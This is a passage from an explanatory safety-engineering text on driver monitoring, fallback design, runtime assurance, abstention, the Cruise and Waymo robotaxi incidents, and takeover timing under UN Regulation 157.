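Under the European reset rule, none of the driver's last three glances at the road would have counted as a reset. The 10-second limit might have produced another warning, depending on what he did earlier.

He is known to have looked away for 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds before impact, and he may have looked away at other moments too. The NTSB estimates 14 to 20 seconds, adding the 4 seconds in the table to the two long glances that set off the earlier alerts, each of which lasted at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds. That total counts the whole first glance, but most of it happened before the last 30 seconds began, because an alert comes at the end of a long glance and the first alert came 29 seconds before impact.

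By the second alert, 8 seconds before impact, the driver's two long glances away from the road totaled 10 to 16 seconds within half a minute. That would have reached Euro NCAP's 10-second limit, unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds between them. The data do not show whether he did. If he did, the count would have restarted with the second glance and reached 10 seconds shortly before the crash, or not at all.

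The 3-second rule would have warned him at least 2 seconds sooner during each long glance, but it still might not have prevented the crash. He got an alert 8 seconds before impact, when the Honda was already in clear view, and was looking at the screen again within 3 seconds.

A driver who has just looked up isn't ready to respond at once. In a 2007 paper that the NTSB cites, Horrey and Wickens described a simulator experiment in which people drove manually. A hazard appeared just after they looked up from a display, about 2.5 seconds before a collision. People who had looked down for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.5 seconds for those who had looked down for less than 1.1 seconds. The first group also crashed more often, and nobody in the second group crashed. This result supports Euro NCAP's 2-second reset more than it supports any particular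 alarm threshold.

Designers can test a timing rule by working out the worst behaviour it allows. Under Ford's rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 for a whole trip. She would watch the road 4 per cent of the time and never hear an alert. Euro NCAP's rule stops that pattern, but it may allow another. A driver could look away four times for 2.4 seconds each, with glances of 0.2 seconds in between, and then watch the road for 2 seconds. If those 2 seconds clear the rule's entire count of time spent looking away, she can repeat this indefinitely and spend almost 80 per cent of the time looking away. A designer could prevent this by making the count fall gradually while the driver watches the road.

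### Looking ahead without paying attention

In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

The camera also saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before impact, which shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and holding the edge of a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text message at that moment. Investigators never gained access to the phone, so they could not tell what was on it. The car had warned her about looking away 26 seconds before the crash.

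The NTSB tested whether the system could have classified a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. In November 2024, investigators put a driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the one in the picture, and had him look at markers around the windscreen and at a phone on top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he put the phone away and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, the system correctly classified his gaze as a different zone. The camera sits below the top of the wheel and faces the driver, so it could not capture what was between her eyes and the road.

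The test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that she could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she did, and the NTSB worded its conclusion the same way.

A camera that could see the phone would solve only part of the problem. The system measures where a driver is looking, which designers use as a substitute for attention because they can't measure attention directly. A driver who is drunk, thinking about work, or waiting for the system to brake may look straight at a stopped car and still respond too late. Designers can add other signals, such as steering or the time a driver takes to react to a prompt, but these also measure attention only indirectly.

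Many older systems inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, a weaker measure than camera monitoring. Before the first fatal American Autopilot crash, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total. Some drivers hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety now tests whether cars can detect this. The NTSB considers the camera in Ford's BlueCruise an improvement on steering force alone. The Insurance Institute and Consumer Reports had also rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

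After the two investigations, the NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new cars. It asked for a system that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and times its alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away. It also asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation.

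The European Union has required all new vehicles since July 2026 to include a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not any automation is on. UN Regulation 171, in effect since 2024, sets the conditions for approving partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance. These systems must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate their warnings if the driver does not respond. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent standard of its own. Euro NCAP's rules are not law anywhere, but carmakers have a commercial reason to meet them.

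### Is "distraction" the cause?

Ergonomists have objected to how investigators describe such crashes. CIEHF wrote its critique after the NTSB's 2020 report gave distraction as a probable cause of a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California. The driver had Autopilot on and a game running on his phone.

According to CIEHF, "distraction" implies that something briefly draws a person away from their main task. The Tesla driver had chosen to turn his attention elsewhere, perhaps for a long time, so driving may no longer have been his main task. CIEHF prefers "inattention" because it doesn't specify why he stopped watching. The choice of word affects the remedy. If a phone distracted the driver, a designer might block the phone. But if the automation had left him with nothing to do, he would find something else to do once the phone was blocked.

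In 2026, the NTSB still wrote "distraction" but attributed it to overreliance on the automation, which answers part of the objection. It had also linked inattention to overreliance in its earlier Level 2 investigations. Yet the probable cause statement for each BlueCruise crash begins with the driver's failure to respond, and neither statement mentions the monitoring system. The faults in that system, which designers can learn from, appear only in the findings and recommendations.

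CIEHF also disputed the NTSB's conclusion that the Tesla driver's familiarity with the car had played no role. He knew how to operate Autopilot, but he may have trusted it too much because he knew it so well.

The BlueCruise evidence fits this argument, though more strongly for the San Antonio crash than for the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood the system, so the NTSB formally ruled out inexperience. In its analysis, the NTSB ruled out inexperience for both crashes. But elsewhere in the report it states that it could not determine how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise, and its formal findings on her crash do not rule out unfamiliarity. Teaching drivers the controls, or demonstrating the system at the dealership, would not correct trust that comes from long experience.

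### Engagement by design

Monitoring is meant to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention. Designers can also structure the driving task to give the driver a reason to keep paying attention. The NTSB calls this promoting engagement by design and considers it a stronger approach than instructions and warnings.

A designer can help keep the driver attentive by having her share the steering with the car. In many cars, the driver has to push the wheel quite hard before the automation gives way, and the automation may then switch off. If the designer reduces the force needed, the driver and the car can steer together. The car then holds the centre of the lane less exactly, and because the driver can feel this, she is less likely to assume that the car needs no help. The NTSB cites a 2024 paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, which found that shared steering improved engagement.

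Shared steering works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it conflicts with selling a hands-free system. BlueCruise does let drivers make small corrections within the lane without switching it off. The NTSB concluded from the cameras' images that the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver was resting her forearms on it.

Another option is to restrict where the system works, as Ford does with its mapped Blue Zones. The car enforces the limit, so Ford doesn't have to trust drivers to obey a manual. The NTSB praised the restriction. It keeps the system away from junctions and pedestrians, but it does nothing to keep drivers attentive on the approved roads, where both crashes happened. If anything, it limits use to the uneventful highways on which people find it hardest to stay alert.

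A designer could also make the monitoring stricter when the driving gets harder. The Philadelphia roadworks had narrower lanes, almost no shoulder and a lower speed limit, but BlueCruise still let the driver look away from the road for 5 seconds, as it would have on an open highway. The NTSB noted that the system didn't lower its alert thresholds or adapt its speed. To adapt, a car first has to recognise the harder conditions. In Philadelphia, the car's map still listed the old limit of 55 mph, although the NTSB thought that the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs.

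The driver's behaviour can also be a reason for the car to tighten its rules. In San Antonio, the two alerts came 21 seconds apart. After the second, BlueCruise could have required the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and it could have refused hands-free mode for the rest of the trip. That would have given the alerts a consequence, without which they can become routine. In Mueller and colleagues' 2025 study of everyday driving, warnings came every few miles. CIEHF expects alarms to seem less urgent as they become more familiar.

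There is less evidence that these measures work than that the problem exists. The NTSB cites research that supports shared steering, but it reports no trial of stricter alerts in roadworks or of withdrawing hands-free mode. A designer who adopts these measures should spend several months measuring where drivers look, since they may adapt to the new rules as they did to the old ones.

A hospital using the insulin adviser could record whether the nurse opened the screen before accepting a rate, but like the Mach-E's camera, this wouldn't show whether she was paying attention. Asking her to enter the change since the last glucose reading would give her a small part in the decision and make a false reading easier to notice. She might still do the subtraction without thinking about it, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, so the hospital would have to check by introducing an implausible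 reading without warning during a simulated shift.

### Convenience or safety

It is not clear that partial automation prevents more harm than it causes, which is the usual reason designers accept the risk of a new safety device. A 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by the NTSB, compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance functions such as automatic braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found no lower crash rate with partial automation and concluded that it is mainly a convenience.

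The NTSB takes much the same view. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected to the marketing of these systems as safety improvements. In the agency's announcement of its findings, she said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). The agency's report describes growing evidence that the systems provide convenience without necessarily making driving safer.

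Ford told The Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Cicchino's study can't refute this, because it covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, before BlueCruise existed. Two crashes can't refute it either, because they don't show how many crashes the system has prevented. But the studies of everyday driving suggest that people pay less attention when partial automation is on, so a fair comparison would have to include the drivers who look away.

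## Deciding what the system does at its limits

Even an attentive driver will miss some hazards, and a robotaxi has no driver. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a machine does when its output is no longer reliable. They need to work out how it will detect the problem, which response is safest, which parts will carry out that response, and who has to know.

Withholding the insulin adviser's recommendation doesn't make the patient safe, because the pump keeps delivering insulin at the last rate until someone changes it. The best response also depends on the fault. If the glucose reading suddenly jumps, the pump can usually stay at its current rate for the few minutes it takes to repeat the sample. But if the patient's feed has stopped, continuing at that rate endangers the patient. A plan might look like this, although intensive-care doctors would have to check the clinical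 choices.

| Fault | How the system detects it | Response | Part that must not share the fault | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible jump in glucose | It compares the reading with the last one. | Keep the current rate and withhold a new one until a second sample arrives. | A sample from a different line | The nurse, with both readings on the screen |
| The feed stops | The feeding pump reports no flow. | Reduce or pause the insulin as the doctor has specified, and recheck glucose. | A direct link between the two pumps | The nurse, through an alarm that names the feed |
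| The adviser crashes | A timer in the insulin pump receives no confirmed rate for 75 minutes. | Sound an alarm, so that the nurse sets the rate by the ward's usual method. | The timer and speaker, which are in the pump | The nurse, then a colleague if nobody responds |

The alarm in the last row has to be in the pump because a crashed adviser can't report its own crash.

A backup's independence matters as much as its quality. In the position paper *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) imagines a laboratory where a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of hazards. But if the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the pair still misses 20 per cent, the same as the researcher alone. Likewise, a nurse who checks the adviser's rate against the ward's usual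 formula gets little protection against a contaminated sample, because the formula uses the same reading.

Google PAIR advises designers to explain why a system gave no result, offer another way forward and, when the stakes are high, check that the alternative is safe. An on-screen message such as "No recommendation: glucose rose from 8 to 19 in an hour. Repeat the sample before changing the rate" follows this advice. "No recommendation: use the ward formula" would send the nurse to a method that repeats the error.

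### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

A fail-safe design responds to a fault by moving to a state where it can do no further harm, usually by stopping. If a lift's cable breaks, for example, its brakes grip the guide rails. But stopping is the wrong response when someone depends on the system to keep running. A ventilator that shuts down after a sensor fault can kill a patient who cannot breathe without it.

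A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault by switching to a backup. A ventilator, for example, might have a second sensor and a battery. This is the wrong approach if the backup has the same fault, or if continuing to operate is itself dangerous. Two computers that run the same insulin model on the same contaminated sample will calculate the same overdose.

A system that degrades gracefully gives up some functions and keeps others. An adviser that loses its link to the feeding pump might still recommend small changes in the insulin rate, and display why it is restricted. But a system that partly works can mislead people more than one that has stopped working. A car that stops steering but still controls its speed feels much as it did before, so drivers can miss the change, as some did in the 2020 Tesla study. *Science of Safe AI* lists how to make systems degrade gracefully as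 an open question.

Designers can also combine these approaches. If a self-driving car's main computer fails on a motorway, the backup steering and brakes need to work only for the minute or so it takes to reach the hard shoulder and stop. The car is then in a minimal risk condition.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry's definition of that term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest available. If BlueCruise stops a car on a motorway at night because the driver has ignored its alerts, the car could be as exposed as the stationary Honda in San Antonio. Designers need to compare the risks of the places where a vehicle could stop, including the risk of getting to each one.

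### Runtime assurance

A learned controller may drive well but be too complex for engineers to prove safe. Runtime assurance lets them use it anyway by pairing it with a much simpler controller whose behaviour they can verify. The learned controller runs while the system is in a safe region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. A monitor switches to the simple controller just before the system could leave that region.

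For example, a learned controller is driving a shuttle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second. Half a second passes before the monitor makes its next check and the brakes respond. The shuttle therefore needs this much room:

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

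With these numbers, the shuttle needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. But the monitor has to allow for the worst thing the learned controller could do before the brakes respond. If the controller could speed the shuttle up by 2 metres per second every second, the shuttle would need about 54 metres, so the designers set the monitor to switch at 55.

If the monitor switches too late, the simple controller can't stop the shuttle in time. When the switch happens 40 metres from an obstacle, the shuttle travels 10 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 30 and hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. Switching at 100 metres avoids this, but the shuttle then also brakes hard for obstacles that the learned controller would have steered around. Standing passengers may fall, and the car behind may hit the shuttle. An operator who tires of needless stops may turn the monitor off.

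Designers also need a rule for switching back to the learned controller. If it resumes as soon as there are 55 metres of clear road, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. The monitor should wait for a wider margin, and the people on board may need to know which controller is active.

The proof holds only while its assumptions are true. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the shuttle needs 90 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor still switches at 55 metres, the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h.

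The monitor also needs the obstacle's location. The Ford in Philadelphia detected the stationary Hyundai too late for even a perfectly verified braking controller, using the same sensor data, to prevent the crash. Control engineers have traditionally guaranteed that a system stays within safe limits under normal conditions, according to *Science of Safe AI*, but learned components such as vision systems are difficult to verify. A second sensor helps only if it fails in different conditions from the first.

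### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A model that gives advice can abstain when its confidence is low. Usually the model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system refers cases that score below some threshold to a person.

In an invented example, a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 300 (3 per cent) wrong. The hospital refers the 1,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores to its radiologists. Those scans contain 180 of the errors, so the 9,000 that the model handles alone contain 120, or 1.3 per cent. This works even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, as long as they rank the scans so that most errors fall near the bottom.

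Each further referral tends to achieve less. If the next 1,000 scans contain 40 errors, referring them as well leaves 80 errors in the remaining 8,000, or 1 per cent. The radiologists would read 25 of these scans for each error, compared with five or six in the first thousand.

A model's confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching checks to the risk of each action and independently verifying the most dangerous ones. A hospital could therefore refer any scan on which a missed finding could be fatal, even if the model's confidence is fairly high.

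The 1.3 per cent figure leaves out the referred patients, who are safer only if the radiologists find the errors. If the radiologists have time to read only 400 of the 1,000 referred scans properly, and approve the model's provisional answer on the rest, about 108 of the 180 errors will get through even if they catch every error in the scans they read. That leaves about 228 errors in the full 10,000 scans, or 2.3 per cent. The hospital could still report that a doctor had signed off every uncertain scan. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review may exist only in name if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the system.

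### Confident answers to unfamiliar cases

Abstention fails in a different way when the model is confident about cases unlike those in its training data. For example, the hospital might buy a new type of scanner that adds 500 scans to the 10,000. If the model gets 200 of the new scans wrong but is confident about all 500, the system refers none of them. The model then handles 9,500 scans alone and makes 320 errors, or 3.4 per cent, which is worse than its original error rate without any referrals. The number of referrals is still 1,000, so the hospital can't detect the problem from it.

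Designers therefore need to check whether an input resembles the training examples as well as how confident the model is. The simplest checks use known limits, such as on the patient's age or the make of scanner. A statistical check can measure how much a scan differs from the training examples. Designers can also run several models and refer the cases on which the models disagree, though models with similar training may make the same mistake.

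These checks detect unusual inputs, so they can flag harmless cases and miss errors. A scan from the new machine may look strange and still be read correctly, while a contaminated blood sample may produce an ordinary glucose value and pass every check.

In 2025, *Science of Safe AI* named anticipating and responding to unfamiliar events as a key challenge in designing control systems. It also reported growing recognition that many methods for making models robust deal with narrow, artificial changes. Researchers often test vision systems on image changes of limited mathematical size, but real cameras encounter rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a car will handle fog or detect that it can't.

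Language models can also lose a warning that an earlier step produced. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe how a poorly supported output can become a polished document that no longer shows uncertainty. If a hospital letter states a tentative diagnosis as fact, the next system to read it has no reason to refer the case. The paper also recommends that a model which answers from retrieved documents abstain when those documents are weak or contradictory.

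### Cruise: a fallback that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. She was seriously injured but survived. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from an investigation report that Cruise commissioned.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her back into the robotaxi's path.

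| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
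| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio. |
| 5.8 | The software enters a degraded mode because of the wheel slip. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for the last time. |

Cruise described the robotaxi's first impact as unavoidable. But the investigators it hired calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane.

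The car's fallback behavior caused the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so ISO 21448 would class this as a functional insufficiency. The car's body had partly hidden the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The fallback therefore relied on the same incomplete picture of the surroundings that had contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

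A simpler check shortened the dragging by detecting wheel slip, which did not require the software to recognise a person. The wheel spun because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. However, the degraded mode slowed the car gradually, and five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop.

By the time remote staff connected, the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision it detects. At the least, he argues, it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving quickly because of earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic.

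The investigation report gives no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the collision. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. Cruise estimated that without the change, its cars might have had a similar dangerous collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Koopman notes that parts of the investigation report are redacted and recommends assuming that it shows Cruise in the best possible light.

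### Waymo: a fallback that waited too long

In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble in San Francisco by waiting at traffic lights that had lost power. A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December had cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for their answer.

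Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But from about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some sat at junctions waiting for a reply.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops. Someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing. Waymo stresses that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

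Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If a power cut raises demand to 900 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After one hour, a car that sends a new request waits half an hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Firefighters at the burning substation had already needed to move a third car that afternoon, well before the surge in requests. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved robotaxis, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA acknowledges that its records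 can't fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

Waymo's hotline for first responders failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. Dispatchers had a similar problem in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response.

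Waymo's support staff contact riders when the software detects an interrupted trip, and riders can call for help from the car's screen or the app. The company tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but they may leave if they judge it best.

Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars were still on the road and had to park or return to their depots, probably past more dark signals, and the power cut had affected some of Waymo's own buildings. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

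The cars had generally recognised that the signals were dark, but the company had no automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about them until after the event. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

Waymo has since added that alert and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. Waymo's filing doesn't give the share of requests in which remote staff told a car not to go, so it is hard to judge how much protection the company has given up.

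The change also covers only power cuts, and an earthquake or flood could cause hundreds of cars to send requests for help for another reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo does not list this among the causes of the delays, but a fallback that needs remote staff has to allow for cars losing contact with them.

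San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test them with the city. In May 2026, Waymo submitted more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, at the request of the regulator's staff (CPUC, 2026).

A car cannot wait indefinitely for help. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026. For each kind of request, designers have to set how long the car waits and what it does if nobody answers. After a collision, it should normally stay still, because someone may be underneath. At a dark traffic signal, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear path, and otherwise move out of the way of emergency vehicles. The company can then test these rules by simulating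 every car asking for help at once while the phone network is down.

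## Handing control back to a person

Some machines issue a takeover request when they reach their limits, instead of stopping or calling remote staff. In a car with conditional automation (Level 3), such as the BMW in its traffic-jam mode, the driver may watch a film while the car drives but must take over when the request comes. By then she may not have looked at the road for several minutes.

### What the driver has to do

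Suppose a driver is watching a film at 120 km/h when her car asks her to take over because the lane closes ahead. The car covers 33 metres every second, or 333 metres in 10 seconds. With invented times for each step, she might use those 10 seconds like this:

| Step | What she does | Time | Distance covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that the sound comes from the car and not the film | 1 s | 33 m |
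| Look | Turns her eyes to the road and mirrors | 1 s | 67 m |
| Understand | Sees that her lane ends and that a lorry is beside her | 3 s | 167 m |
| Decide | Chooses to drop in behind the lorry | 1 s | 200 m |
| Act | Brakes and starts to steer | 1 s | 233 m |
| Regain steady control | Settles into the new lane at a safe speed | 3 s | 333 m |

The steps overlap in practice. But if she needs six seconds instead of three to make sense of the traffic, she will only be starting to steer when she reaches the closure. The car can detect that her hands are on the wheel, but not whether she has seen the lorry.

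### How long people take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. Researchers usually time a takeover from the request to the start of manual driving, but they disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands touch the wheel. Liang and colleagues say it starts with the first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its range.

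The choice of measure matters because people take about the same time to get their hands back on the wheel even when a situation is much harder to understand. The first deliberate input is a better measure, but it still comes before the last step in the table. A driver could start steering after two seconds and still be swerving after six.

The review cites a 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. For 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the shorter figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

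A designer also needs to know how long slower drivers take. The next table uses results that Liang and colleagues collected from three studies published between 2016 and 2019. Its last two columns show the average plus two standard deviations. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 44 would be slower than that.

| Driver and situation | Average | Standard deviation | Average plus two standard deviations | Distance at 120 km/h |
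|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video, with a visual and vibrating alert | 1.9 s | 0.8 s | 3.5 s | 116 m |
| Younger, no other activity, light traffic | 2.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 151 m |
| Younger, no other activity, heavy traffic | 3.5 s | 1.2 s | 5.9 s | 195 m |
| Younger, reading | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | 7.2 s | 240 m |
| Older, reading | 4.3 s | 1.8 s | 8.0 s | 267 m |

The real share of slower drivers is probably higher, because takeover times don't follow a bell curve. Most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. The rows differ in more than the driver's activity. For instance, the readers had no urgent hazard to avoid, so they may have taken their time. Age had a clear effect in the reading study but not in the traffic study.

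*Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, a meta-analysis, found that drivers take longer to resume control after activities that occupy their hands or block their view of the road.

Drivers who take back control quickly may do it badly. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, summarised by the Greek road-safety observatory NRSO, shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more weaving within the lane. Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, they took over in 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 when they had 11. If a designer sees every driver respond within 3 seconds, the drivers may be rushing.

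### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues define the time budget as:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues used the budgets that earlier studies recommended to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, or nearly 9 seconds in total.

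That total may be too low because it is based on average drivers. Also, eight of the 11 studies listed in the review recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one, so they can't show whether drivers would have done better with more time. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds, but two studies in the review found that this may not be enough.

A designer would start from 8 seconds for the slower older readers in the table. A 2021 study by Li and colleagues found that a buffer of at least 4 seconds was needed to keep collisions below its chosen limit. Together these make 12 seconds, in which a vehicle at 120 km/h travels 400 metres. The figures come from different experiments, so this is only a first estimate to test.

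A request can also come too early. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm and go back to her film. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve with more warning time up to a point and then get worse, but they don't give a figure for the best amount. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time from the traffic, her posture and where she is looking. Camera-based measures of attention are still at an early stage, so a designer should not shorten the warning time just because the car predicts a quick response.

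Slowing down is a more dependable way to gain time. A vehicle takes 10 seconds to travel 333 metres at 120 km/h, but 15 seconds at 80 km/h.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane without supervision at up to 130 km/h. The cars may do this only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

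The timing of the request depends on its cause. If an event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. If the event could not be foreseen, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car must send the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also send the request immediately after a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles her seatbelt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

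If the car is travelling at 120 km/h and nobody responds, the sequence could run as follows. The distances assume the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
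| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration | 133 m |
| From 10 s | Turns on the hazard lights and begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic safe stop | 333 m |
| About 18 s | Comes to a standstill | 472 m |

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop, and manufacturers can make the wait longer. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. The driver can take over at any point during the stop, which gives slower drivers some extra time. Once the car has stopped, it must stay where it is until someone moves it manually, and the driver can't use the system again until she restarts the car.

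The regulation does not depend on the driver to avoid an obstacle ahead. A car approved for 120 km/h must have sensors that reach at least 130 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. Many drivers who are reading would not have started steering by then. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop itself in 111 metres on a dry road, and the regulation requires it to slow down when its sensors or brakes would not let it stop in time.

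It is less strict about drivers who fall asleep. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing a takeover request, then waits at least 10 more seconds before it begins stopping. A driver who fell asleep just after the car detected two signs could travel for 55 seconds, or 1.8 kilometres, before the car began to stop. The car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if the car also meets a situation it can't handle.

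Two of the rules make it clearer who is driving. During a takeover request, the car may hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if it also confirms she is attentive, for example by detecting that she is looking at the road. After handing over control, it may not switch by itself to a lesser function that still steers or controls the speed. This explains why the BMW in the TNO tests returned to fully manual driving.

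The signal for the end of automated driving is weaker. The regulation requires the car to remove the symbol or instruction it was displaying. It also requires a sound, but not if the takeover request already included one. After an ordinary takeover, the only confirmation may therefore be that something has disappeared from the display, as in Sarter and Woods's glideslope test. A manufacturer can do better by adding a "You are driving" message that stays on the display.

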